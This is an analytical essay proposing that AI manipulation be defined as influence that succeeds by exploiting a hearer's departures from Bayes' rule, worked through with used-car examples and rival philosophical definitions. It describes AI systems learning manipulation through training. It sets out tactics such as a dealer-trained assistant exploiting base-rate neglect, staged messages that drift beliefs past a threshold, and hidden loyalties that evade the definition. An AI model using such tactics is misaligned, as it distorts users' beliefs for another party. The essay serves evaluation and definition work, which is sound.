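# Defining AI manipulation as influence that exploits departures from Bayesian updating

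## What needs defining, and how Bayesian updating works

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people ordinarily distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. Defining it has become a technical problem because AI systems now advise, teach and argue with many people, and anyone who wants a system to do those things without manipulating needs a rule for identifying manipulation. One candidate standard is Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim.

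Developers need such a rule because an AI system can learn to manipulate people even if no developer intends it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models imitate internet text, which contains plenty of manipulation, and that training a system to win approval, clicks or watch time can reward further manipulation. The paper's example is a recommender that nudges users into a long video series, which they then keep watching because they have already spent hours on it.

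Evaluators face the same difficulty more sharply, because they must decide what to count. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. Participants gave their opinion on a question of policy, finance or health before and after talking to a model or, in the control group, reading static information cards. The researchers called their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative", because a change could come from ordinary persuasion or from manipulation. They also counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages, and found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does not separate the two. It says a significant shift of opinion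 indicates "successful persuasion and manipulation", and it reports scores between 82.2% and 98.8% for six models. That measure counts equally against a model that talks someone out of a false belief about vaccines and a model that frightens someone into one.

Regulators have tended to require harm as well. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This requirement reduces the number of cases covered, but someone still has to decide which techniques exploit a vulnerability.

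### Between persuasion and coercion

Manipulation is ordinarily contrasted with coercion at one end and rational persuasion at the other, and these two ends are easy to describe. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines two people who want Valerie's money. Cody says "your money or your life", and Rick, a charity worker, tells her the moral reasons for helping people in need. Cody coerces her and Rick tries to persuade her rationally, and neither manipulates her.

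Some influence is neither persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. He has already tried giving her reasons, and he is unwilling to use force. He might exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. He might also draw her attention to some feature of Y that she fears, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y. People commonly call all of these manipulation, though whether some of them qualify depends on the details. For instance, if Y is seriously wrong, perhaps Tonya ought to feel guilty. "Neither persuasion nor coercion" is also too broad a definition of manipulation. In Todd's example, a man wears cologne on a date, hoping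 to influence his companion without giving any reasons, and few people would accuse him of manipulation.

Some manipulation works by changing a person's situation rather than their psychology, which matters for any definition based on beliefs. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man named Smith, refused a bed at a psychiatric clinic, climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police conclude that he is a suicide risk and bring him back to the clinic, where the admitting officer now has little choice but to admit him. Smith manipulated the police by changing their beliefs, but he manipulated the admitting officer by changing the situation, which the officer may have understood perfectly well. A rule about how people revise their beliefs might cover what Smith did to the police, but it would hardly apply to what he did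 to the officer. Chatbots influence people mostly through their psychology, which is some reason to think that such a rule would cover a good part of what developers worry about.

### What a formal definition would add

Informal accounts of manipulation tend to rely on an unstated standard. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. This implies that judgment can go wrong, but gives an evaluator no way to tell what sound judgment would have been. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly criticizes existing notions as either too vague to implement or hard to apply across domains. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) also finds the popular idea that manipulation "bypasses rationality" harder to turn into a working test than the rival idea of hidden influence.

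A formal definition would supply the missing standard. An evaluator could calculate how much a message should have changed someone's beliefs and compare that with how much it did. A developer could penalise the difference in training, or write the definition into the documents that describe how a model should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's description of its intentions for the Claude models plays a crucial role in training them and directly shapes what they do. A bad definition in such a document would therefore be risky, since a loophole in the wording could become part of the model's behaviour.

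The "speaker" is whoever does the influencing, and the "hearer" is the person influenced. Under the Bayesian proposal, influence is manipulative if it works on the real hearer but would have failed on an imagined hearer who starts with the same beliefs, receives the same message and revises those beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

### Bayesian updating in odds form

The definition therefore depends on what Bayes' rule requires. For example, a woman is thinking of buying a used car of a model known for gearbox trouble. Before she drives it, she assigns a probability of 0.2 to the gearbox being worn, which is her prior. She also knows that a worn gearbox whines on 60% of test drives and one in good condition on 20%. On her test drive, the gearbox whines.

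The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. Her prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The whine is three times as probable if the gearbox is worn as it is if the gearbox is sound (0.6 divided by 0.2), and this figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

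One to four, times three, gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 0.43. That is her posterior.

She would also have learned something if the car had stayed quiet. Silence has probability 0.4 with a worn gearbox and 0.8 with a sound one, so its likelihood ratio is 1/2. Her odds would fall from 1:4 to 1:8, and her probability to 1/9, or about 0.11. Counting cars gives the same answers. Of 100 such cars, 20 have worn gearboxes and 12 of those whine, while 80 have sound gearboxes and 16 of those whine. Worn gearboxes therefore account for 12 of the 28 cars that whine, or 3/7, and 8 of the 72 that stay quiet, or 1/9.

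The prior sets the starting odds, and the likelihood ratio determines how much the evidence changes them. A more suspicious buyer, who began at 0.5, would multiply even odds by the same 3 and finish at 0.75. The two buyers still disagree after hearing the same noise, though neither has made a mistake in updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free of bias. A definition of manipulation based only on updating takes the hearer's prior as given, however odd it is.

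Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change a belief. When Irving tells Tonya for the tenth time that X is the better choice, he would very probably say so whether or not it were true. His tenth statement is therefore almost useless as evidence, and if it noticeably changes her confidence that X is better, something other than Bayesian updating caused the change.

The car buyer can also work out, before she drives, what to expect of her own later opinion. By her figures the car will whine with probability 0.28, which would take her to 0.43, and stay quiet with probability 0.72, which would take her to 0.11. Averaging the two gives

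0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11 = 0.2

once the rounding is undone, and 0.2 is where she began. Mathematicians call this the martingale property: a Bayesian's expected posterior, by her own probabilities, equals her prior. The identity behind it appears under the name "Mixing" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), and it holds for any piece of evidence. A Bayesian can expect a test to change her mind, but she cannot expect it to change her mind in a particular direction.

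This property can fail when people update badly, and a speaker can benefit when it does. Suppose the buyer moves to 0.43 if she hears a whine but ignores silence and stays at 0.2. Her average is now 0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.26, up from 0.2. A rival dealer who wants her to distrust the car can therefore raise her distrust, on average, just by suggesting a test drive.

The words "by her own probabilities" matter because someone with more information can expect a different average. A mechanic who already knows that the gearbox is worn puts the chance of a whine at 0.6, and so expects the buyer's posterior to average 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 × 0.11, or 0.30. An informed and honest speaker can thus reasonably expect to move a perfect Bayesian towards the truth. If a chatbot shifts a thousand people towards some claim on average, that alone does not show that any of them updated badly.

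### Why Bayes' rule counts as a standard

Philosophers have defended the rule mainly by showing the bad consequences of breaking it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. In the simplest case, from *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone assigns a probability of 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation. For that person, $75 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 is a fair price for one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so buying both for $105 guarantees a $5 loss.

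David Lewis extended the idea from beliefs at one moment to changes of belief, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out bet by bet. Suppose the car buyer plans to raise her probability that the gearbox is worn to 0.60 if she hears a whine, when Bayes' rule gives only 0.43. Before the drive, she makes two deals with a bookmaker, both at prices that are fair by her current probabilities. She sells the bookmaker a ticket for $42.86 that pays $100 if the gearbox is worn, with the sale cancelled if the car doesn't whine. She also buys, for $4.80, a side bet that pays $17.14 if the car whines. If it does whine, she values the ticket at $60 and buys it back at that price, losing $17.14. The side bet covers that loss, but she is still out the $4.80 she paid for it. If the car stays quiet, the ticket sale is cancelled and she again loses $4.80.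 In general, the sure loss equals the gap between the planned posterior and the Bayesian one, multiplied by the probability of the evidence and the ticket's payout.

A well-known limit of this argument is that it applies only to people who settle in advance on a plan to deviate from Bayesian updating. Someone who overreacts on the day, without having planned to, faces no guaranteed loss, and she can also decline to bet. Victims of manipulation do not usually plan their mistakes, so the argument fits them less well. But a speaker who can predict a hearer's overreaction is in roughly the bookmaker's position, which is close to the situation the Bayesian definition is meant to describe.

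Accuracy arguments concern truth rather than money. They score a degree of belief by how near it is to the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some other set would have been nearer the truth however things turned out. Philosophers have extended this approach to updating. In the car example, error can be measured as the square of the distance from the truth. By the buyer's own prior figures, once the car whines, a posterior of 0.43 has an expected error of 0.245, the lowest of any number, while 0.60 has an expected error of 0.274.

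Nobody meets this standard. People do not have exact probabilities in their heads, and the ones they report are often inconsistent with each other, so some critics doubt that people can be obliged to follow it. This objection is weaker here than in epistemology, because a standard for judging influence need not be one that hearers can meet. But since everyone departs from Bayes' rule, a departure alone cannot count as manipulation, or every conversation would qualify. For influence to be manipulative, its success must depend on the departure.

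Bayes' rule also applies only to beliefs, not desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes norms of this sort as applying to attitudes whose role is to represent the way the world is. Decision theory represents what a person values separately, as utilities. Two people can agree on the chance of rain and disagree about whether to carry an umbrella without either being irrational. When Irving threatens to sulk, Tonya may correctly judge that he will and give in because she cannot bear it, as a perfect Bayesian with her attachments might.

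Some cases are hard even when the influence is on beliefs, and four kinds of influence test the definition best: selective truth, honest argument, emotional appeals and framing. The choice of which accurate nutrition facts to print on a packet can steer shoppers towards health and away from taste. An honest argument can change someone's mind without new evidence, by drawing out a consequence of what she already knew. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may sway people who already knew the risks well. And some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate.

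## Writing the Bayesian definition down

Legal scholars developed the idea that manipulation works through errors of judgement before computer scientists did. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Hanson and Kysar (1999) asked what profit-seeking firms would do with the cognitive biases that psychologists had been documenting. They argued that manufacturers control advertising, promotion and prices, and so can exploit whichever biases make a product look safer. Other lawyers had treated those biases as fixed, and debated whether consumers tend to overestimate or underestimate product risks. Hanson and Kysar defined manipulation as the use of cognitive biases to influence people's perceptions and, through these, their behaviour. On their account, manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, because competition drives out firms that fail to profit from biases and leaves those that do, whether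 or not they know about the biases.

In the third article of the series, however, Hanson and Kysar (2000) use rational utility maximization, not Bayes' rule, as the standard from which consumers' thinking departs. That standard covers what people want as well as what they believe. The biases they had surveyed in 1999 include the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it, which need not involve any mistake about probabilities.

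Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, called market manipulation "nudging for profit". He argued that online firms can take it further because they can discover a particular customer's weaknesses and even trigger them. In one example, a doughnut shop texts an obese man who is trying not to snack, when he is least likely to resist. He may have no false beliefs about doughnuts, so a definition based on how people revise their beliefs would miss the case.

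The closest precedent for the Bayesian definition comes from game theory. Franke and van Rooij (2015), in *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda*, describe a hearer who must choose between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble that pays −1, 1, 3, 7, −1 or 1 in six equally likely states of the world. The gamble averages 5/3, so she takes the 2. If a speaker truthfully tells her that the actual state is not one of the last two, the gamble's average rises to 5/2 and she switches to it, which leaves her 3 worse off if the actual state is the first. But if she knows that the speaker wants her to gamble whatever the state, and she reasons perfectly about why the speaker told her this, she will not fall for it. Franke and van Rooij conclude that ideally rational hearers usually see through attempts to mislead them. Successful manipulation therefore has to exploit a weakness, such as ignorance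 of the speaker's motives, shallow reasoning about them, or a cognitive bias.

Franke and van Rooij were predicting when manipulation succeeds, not defining it, and they use the word for any purposeful influence, including influence that benefits the hearer. Their prediction can still serve as a criterion: influence is manipulative if an ideally rational hearer would have resisted it.

Most definitions of manipulation written for AI systems do not name a standard. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system's communication manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the system bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. That definition does not mention biases, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) in effect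 includes them by defining manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in someone's decision-making processes. *Abstract model of human bias*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, is more formal. It assumes that an AI can change which of two options a person prefers by choosing between logically equivalent descriptions of them.

Other formal work uses the word differently. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, define manipulation as deliberately using someone as an instrument while concealing it from them, with no reference to how the victim weighs evidence. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) applies the term to a player who truthfully reveals some of her future moves, and does not model belief updating. In *Memory Manipulation* (2026), the victim is a perfect Bayesian. The manipulator makes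 memories that favour one claim easier to recall, and if the victim still recalls nothing, she rationally takes that as evidence against the claim. The manipulation changes the spread of her posteriors but not their average, as the martingale property requires. *Preparing a (quantum) belief system* (2017) finds much more scope for manipulation when beliefs do not obey classical probability. In its example, drawing a shopper's attention to a smartphone's glamour is enough to make her willing to buy it.

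None of these works states the Bayesian definition in full. It is a reconstruction that combines Hanson and Kysar's account of exploited biases with Franke and van Rooij's ideal hearer, using Bayes' rule to define "ideal". Several details remain open, and even in a simple case, how they are settled changes whether an influence counts as manipulation.

### An honest warning to a biased buyer

A woman is thinking of buying a used car, and she believes there is a 0.1 probability that it has a serious engine fault. She won't buy it if that probability rises above 0.5. She asks an AI assistant to check the service history, and it truthfully reports that the previous owner repeatedly had to top up the coolant. It adds that such entries appear in the records of 40% of cars with the fault and 10% of cars without it, which makes the likelihood ratio 4.

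Her Bayesian counterpart, the imagined hearer who updates perfectly, goes from odds of 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The counterpart buys the car.

The woman herself neglects base rates, meaning that she gives too little weight to how unlikely the fault was to begin with. Economists often describe such errors with a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, states it for probabilities, and in odds it becomes

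posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 produces base-rate neglect, and an α above 1 gives the prior too much weight. A hearer with β below 1 underreacts to new evidence, and one with β above 1 overreacts. A departure is any systematic difference of this kind between a hearer's posterior and the counterpart's.

Suppose the woman has β = 1 and α = 0.5. Raising a number to the power of a half means taking its square root, so she treats prior odds of 1:9 as if they were 1:3. Multiplying by 4 gives 4:3, a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, so she walks away.

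Her probability rose by 0.47, while the counterpart's rose by 0.21. The difference of 0.26 is the excess shift, the part of her change that the counterpart would not have made. It is 56% of her total shift.

### Process or outcome

A drafter can define manipulation by how the influence works or by its effect on the hearer. Under the first definition, the process version, influence is manipulative if it would have failed on the hearer's Bayesian counterpart. The test is whether the speaker relied on the hearer's bad reasoning, which is what people usually object to in manipulation. An evaluator can apply it without knowing whether the car is faulty.

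But the assistant's warning would not have stopped the counterpart from buying the car. Under the process version, the warning is therefore manipulative, even though it was true and relevant and the assistant may have known nothing about how the woman tends to think. Training a system on this version would teach it to withhold true warnings from people who might overreact to them.

Whether a message counts as manipulation also depends oddly on the hearer's prior. Suppose the assistant sends the same warning to many buyers who share the woman's bias and her threshold of 0.5. Under the definition, the warning manipulates only those with priors between about 0.06 and 0.2. Buyers with higher priors would walk away even if they updated perfectly, and buyers with lower priors will buy the car despite their bias.

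The outcome version counts influence as manipulative if it leaves the hearer further from the Bayesian posterior than silence would. This seems less likely to classify honest speech as manipulative, since a true warning usually brings people closer to where the evidence points. But applying it requires a measure of distance, and the obvious measures give different results. Measured in probability, the warning leaves the woman 0.26 above the Bayesian posterior, while silence would have left her 0.21 below it, so the warning is manipulative. The natural alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. It turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each doubling of the odds is a step of the same length. On this scale the warning leaves her 1.10 from the posterior and silence would have left her 1.39 from it, so the warning is acceptable.

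Both scales are legitimate. Log-odds measure the strength of evidence, while probabilities determine what someone can expect to gain or lose by a choice. Accuracy scores disagree in the same way. The counterpart would expect the woman to be more accurate at 0.10 than at 0.57 under squared error, but more accurate at 0.57 under the logarithmic score, which penalises a person by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what turned out to be true.

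The meaning of "silence" is also unclear. Kobayashi points out that a hearer with α below 1 moves towards even odds whenever she updates, even on an uninformative message. If the assistant had only remarked on the colour of the car, Grether's rule would still have moved the woman from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 0.25. That happens to be close to the Bayesian posterior, and compared with 0.25 the warning is manipulative on both scales.

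| What the assistant does | Her probability of a fault | Distance from 0.31 in probability | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.39 |
| Makes an empty remark | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Gives the warning | 0.57 | 0.26 | 1.10 |

The drift depends on the rule used to model the hearer. Kobayashi also describes linear underreaction, in which a hearer's belief moves only a fixed fraction of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior. Under this rule, an empty message does not change her belief, so the two kinds of silence have the same effect.

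The outcome version is also lenient towards speakers who exploit biases. Because silence would leave the woman well below the Bayesian posterior, a speaker may push her an equal distance above it without penalty. Her posterior can then be as high as 0.52 if we measure distance in probability, or 0.64 if we measure it in log-odds, and at either figure she rejects a car that the counterpart would buy. The process version is therefore the better starting point, provided that something else protects the honest assistant.

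### Beliefs or actions

Whether influence "would have failed" depends on what counts as success. In the car example, success was an action, walking away. A definition based on actions focuses on the changes that matter most to people, and an evaluator can more easily observe whether someone bought a car than how probable they think a claim is.

However, whether this counts as manipulation then depends on the threshold above which the woman walks away. If it were 0.6, she would buy the car despite the warning, as the counterpart does. If it were 0.3, both of them would reject it. The departure doesn't change what she does in either case, so there is no manipulation, although her excess shift is still 0.26. This is a serious gap for a system that talks to someone every day, because the system could distort that person's opinions for months before they acted on any of them.

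A definition based on beliefs closes that gap, but since nobody updates perfectly, it has to specify how much excess counts as manipulation. It is probably best to define manipulation by beliefs and use actions to judge how serious a case is. A drafter who prefers actions should at least give the Bayesian counterpart the hearer's own preferences. Otherwise a hearer who would reject a car at 0.2 merely out of caution will seem to have reasoned badly.

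### Whose prior, and what evidence

So far the counterpart has started from the woman's own prior of 0.1. Suppose it starts instead from the assistant's prior, and the assistant knows that 30% of cars of this model and age have the fault. A counterpart that started at 0.3 and updated perfectly would reach 0.63 and walk away. The warning would then work on the counterpart too, so the definition would not count it as manipulation.

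This has some appeal, since the woman's error has brought her close to the view of someone better informed. But it would also let speakers judge everyone's reactions by their own opinions. A system that was convinced of something false could treat any trick that brought people round to its view as harmless. Using the hearer's prior avoids this, but it means accepting whatever prejudices she has.

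The drafter also has to say when to take that prior, because a speaker can divide a message into parts. Kobayashi analyses a persuader who wants to raise a hearer's belief above a threshold of one half, and proves that two steps can achieve more than one if the hearer neglects base rates. An uninformative first step lets her belief drift towards the threshold. In the car example, the assistant could begin with the empty remark, which raises the woman's belief to 0.25. The same warning would then raise it to 0.70 rather than 0.57. The order and timing of the evidence make no difference to a Bayesian, who still ends at 0.31.

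The evaluator would miss this trick if it judged each message separately, each time resetting the counterpart's belief to the woman's current one. The empty remark would pass because it changes no decision. The warning would also pass, because the counterpart would start at 0.25, move to 0.57 and walk away. The definition should therefore use the prior from before the conversation and treat the whole conversation as a single message.

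The counterpart also needs likelihoods. A perfect Bayesian with a prior of 0.1 would reach 0.57 if she believed the likelihood ratio was 12 rather than 4. Kobayashi cites a more general result by Bohren and Hauser, that many non-Bayesian rules produce the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied with a mistaken model of the world. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the woman's posterior alone whether she reasons badly or is misinformed about coolant. Here the assistant gave her the figures, so a ratio of 12 would contradict what she had just heard. In general, the counterpart should have the hearer's information without her mistakes in using it. Where the hearer has no information about how strong a piece of evidence is, the evaluator will have to supply a reasonable figure.

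Her information may include facts about the speaker, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the assistant belongs to a rival dealer and searched ten independent indicators, each as informative as the coolant record, for one bad sign to report. About 99% of faulty cars would show at least one such sign, but so would 65% of sound ones, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. A counterpart who knew how the assistant had searched would raise her probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.14.

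The definition is easier to apply if the evidence is only the content of a message, because nobody has to speculate about the speaker's motives. But sensible people do consider who is talking to them, and Bayes' rule tells them to use everything they have learned, including the fact that this speaker chose to say this. In Franke and van Rooij's gamble case, whether a naive hearer who accepts has been manipulated depends on which evidence counts. The hearer's Bayesian counterpart also accepts if it considers only the content, so there is no manipulation, but it refuses if it also considers the speaker's motives, in which case the hearer has been manipulated.

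The wider reading is better, but the counterpart should know only as much about the speaker as the hearer does. If the woman has no idea that the assistant works for a rival, her counterpart will be fooled too. Franke and van Rooij count that kind of unawareness among the weaknesses that manipulators exploit. But such unawareness is not a departure from Bayes' rule, so a speaker that hides its motives well enough can escape the Bayesian definition.

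### All of the shift or part of it

In loose statements of the definition, influence is manipulative if it succeeds "only because" the hearer updates badly. Read strictly, this means that the departure from Bayesian updating was enough by itself to make the influence succeed. In the car example, the woman's bias alone would have taken her to 0.25 and the evidence alone to 0.31, and only the two together brought her past 0.5. The strict reading would therefore clear the assistant, but it would also clear almost any manipulator who included some real evidence. The process version uses a weaker reading, which requires only that the influence would have failed without the departure.

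A drafter could instead define manipulation as a matter of degree. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) treats whether someone was manipulated as a yes-or-no question, but places manipulative practices on a spectrum according to how likely they are to exploit people's vulnerabilities. The excess shift is another way to measure the degree of manipulation.

The size of the excess shift is a better measure than its share of the total shift. The woman's excess shift is 56% of her total shift in probability but only 44% in log-odds, so whether her bias caused most of the shift depends on the scale. A speaker could also easily evade a limit on the share by adding honest evidence until the excess was a small enough part of the total.

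### Adding exploitation or harm

The process version still treats the honest assistant as a manipulator. An exploitation clause corrects this by requiring that the speaker chose the message because of the departure, or that training led it to do so. Suppose two assistants, one of them the rival dealer's, send the woman the same warning. With the clause added, only the rival's assistant manipulates her. The dealer trained it by rewarding it whenever a customer decided not to buy someone else's car, and it learned to lead with coolant records because buyers who neglect base rates overreact to them. The other assistant tells everyone about every warning sign it finds. It would have told a perfect Bayesian the same thing, so her bias doesn't explain what it said.

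The reference to training matters because it may be unclear whether an AI system intends anything. Hanson and Kysar made a similar allowance for firms that come to exploit biases through competition rather than by design. An evaluator could check for exploitation by having the system talk to simulated customers who update perfectly and seeing whether it still leads with coolant records. Carroll and colleagues describe a related test for intent, which checks whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently.

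To separate systematic manipulation from error, Kenton and colleagues instead require that the human's response benefit the system, as measured by its objective. But an honest assistant may also earn a reward for a warning that customers find useful, so benefit alone cannot distinguish its warning from the rival's. Carroll and colleagues note that looking only at the objective also misses manipulation that a model imitates. The model might copy sales patter that a human wrote to exploit base-rate neglect, without ever having gained anything by it. To cover this case, "because of the departure" should extend to why the human wrote the patter.

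The clause treats the assistants differently even though the woman makes the same mistake with either one and an evaluator who sees only the conversation cannot tell them apart. Under the clause, an assistant that notices her overreacting and does nothing also does not count as manipulative. A drafter could extend the clause to cover speakers who know about a departure and disregard it. The assistant could still give its warning, and could add that, by her own estimate of the odds, only about 4 in 13 cars with such a record have the fault.

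A harm condition would narrow the definition in a different way, but it is hard to decide whether the warning harmed the woman. Her threshold of 0.5 makes sense if she would gain as much from a sound car as she would lose on a faulty one. If that amount is $1,000, then at the Bayesian posterior buying the car is worth about $385 on average, and her overreaction costs her that much in expectation. If the car is faulty, her overreaction has saved her $1,000. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with baselines. Measuring harm as change from a person's initial state, for instance, counts someone as harmed when a news service keeps her well informed. Kenton and colleagues leave harm out of their definition because they would rather know about manipulation even when it benefits someone. That seems right for a definition, since a developer or regulator can consider harm separately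 when deciding which manipulation to forbid.

With these choices, a speaker manipulates a hearer if two conditions hold. First, over a conversation, the speaker leads her to a belief that her Bayesian counterpart would not have reached from the same messages. Second, the speaker chose those messages, or training led it to choose them, because of that difference. The counterpart starts with the hearer's prior from before the conversation and knows everything she knows about the speaker. Small differences between her posterior and the counterpart's do not count.

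### Using one bias to cancel another

People can also react too little to evidence, and a speaker may then use a second bias to make up for the first. Suppose another buyer starts at 0.1 and, being more cautious, will walk away above 0.25. She gives her prior its proper weight, but her β is 0.5, so she treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were 2. After the coolant warning she reaches 0.18 and is still willing to buy, while her counterpart reaches 0.31 and walks away.

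The assistant has noticed this and tells her a vivid story about a family whose engine failed on a motorway at night. The story contains no new information about her car, but it frightens her into giving the coolant record its full weight. Her probability rises to 0.31, exactly the Bayesian posterior, and she too walks away.

Judged as a whole, this conversation is not manipulative under either version of the definition. The buyer ends where her counterpart does, and much closer to the Bayesian posterior than if the assistant had said nothing. The assistant certainly chose the story for its effect on a biased mind, but the exploitation clause doesn't change the result. It only adds a requirement for counting a conversation as manipulative, and this one already doesn't count without it.

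Hanson and Kysar's definition does cover the story, because the story uses a bias to influence someone's perceptions. But they distinguish speakers who do this to inform from speakers who do it to mislead. They discuss a proposal that regulators write product warnings with vivid, personal information, because people respond to it more than to statistics. In their view, regulators would use such methods to make people's perceptions of risk accurate, while manufacturers would use them to make people underestimate risk.

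The verdict changes if the evaluator considers the story by itself. A counterpart who had already reached 0.18 would learn nothing from the story and would still buy the car, so the story is manipulative on the process version. Treating the conversation as a single message stops speakers from exploiting the drift in a hearer's beliefs, but it also allows the story to pass the test. A drafter who finds this unacceptable can require each message to pass as well as the whole conversation, but many vivid public health warnings would then count as manipulative too.

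## Rival definitions: bypassed reasoning and reflective endorsement

Many people would call the motorway story manipulative even though it leaves the buyer with the right probability. They would say the assistant appealed to her fear when it should have given her reasons to consider. Most philosophical definitions of manipulation start from complaints like this one. The bypassing account defines manipulation as influence that gets around or undermines people's capacity to reason, whatever they end up believing.

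An evaluator who applies the bypassed-reasoning account checks whether the hearer's reasoning played any part in forming her beliefs. One who applies the Bayesian definition checks whether those beliefs match what correct reasoning would have produced. The two tests can give different results. A buyer who neglects base rates might deliberate over the coolant figures for a whole evening and still reach the wrong probability, 0.57. A patient who believes her cardiologist without deliberating may well be right to do so by the Bayesian test.

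### Going around someone's reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives one of the more usable versions of the account in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015). He calls an attempt to influence someone's choice manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage her capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, while a deer warning sign on a remote road is clearly not manipulative. Sunstein borrows psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Manipulators often target System 1 and try to keep System 2 out of the decision.

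Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would count as manipulators a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice and a transport department that runs a graphic campaign against texting at the wheel. The word lets an evaluator exclude them but leaves open how much deliberation is enough. Sunstein thinks this openness is proper, and suggests that a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. He also holds that manipulation must be intentional. If so, a chatbot manipulates nobody unless it has intentions of its own or we can attribute its developer's or user's intentions to it.

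T. M. Wilkinson's definition, which Sunstein quotes, requires success as well as intention. The manipulator influences someone by methods that "pervert choice", and treats people as "tools and fools". An evaluator could apply Sunstein's definition to a transcript, because it covers attempts, but to apply Wilkinson's she would have to find out whether anyone changed their mind. Neither writer gives a procedure for telling a perverted choice from a sound one, and Sunstein concedes that the idea of perverting choice needs further definition.

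"Bypassing" is also hard to define. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it could literally mean influence that works without any input from deliberation, as people imagine hypnosis does. But then none of the tactics that Irving might use on Tonya would be manipulation. If it means any influence that is not rational, the definition includes too much. For example, someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the other person to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, which often relies more on feeling than on facts. Defenders of the account can answer that emotions are part of good reasoning, but they then have to say which appeals to emotion are fair, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

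### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a narrower version of the idea in 2019, writing that "manipulation is hidden influence". They mean influence that a person is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this definition as especially influential. It fits framing effects and websites that exploit biases their users don't know they have.

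It also seems to cover the rival dealer's assistant that conceals whom it works for, a case the Bayesian definition misses. But whether this hidden loyalty counts as manipulation depends on what has to be hidden. Michael Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* lists three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the message was produced. If hiding the last were enough, all unlabeled AI-generated text would be manipulative.

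The main objection is that much manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone conceals nothing. Klenk describes an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, and buyers who know what the agent is doing. He also describes the "roach motel", a design that makes a service tedious to cancel, which its victims usually understand. Some defenders reply that the manipulator hides an intention rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad takes this view, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to deny the intention plausibly. This reply may fit Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but it doesn't fit the teenager, whose intention is obvious.

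Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stops being manipulation once someone exposes it, the natural remedy is to train people to be more alert, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim. The Bayesian definition has less of this problem. Once the buyer learns who pays for her assistant, her Bayesian counterpart would believe something different. If she still believes the assistant as much as before, the influence is more clearly manipulative than it was before she learned this.

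### The wording in laboratories and in law

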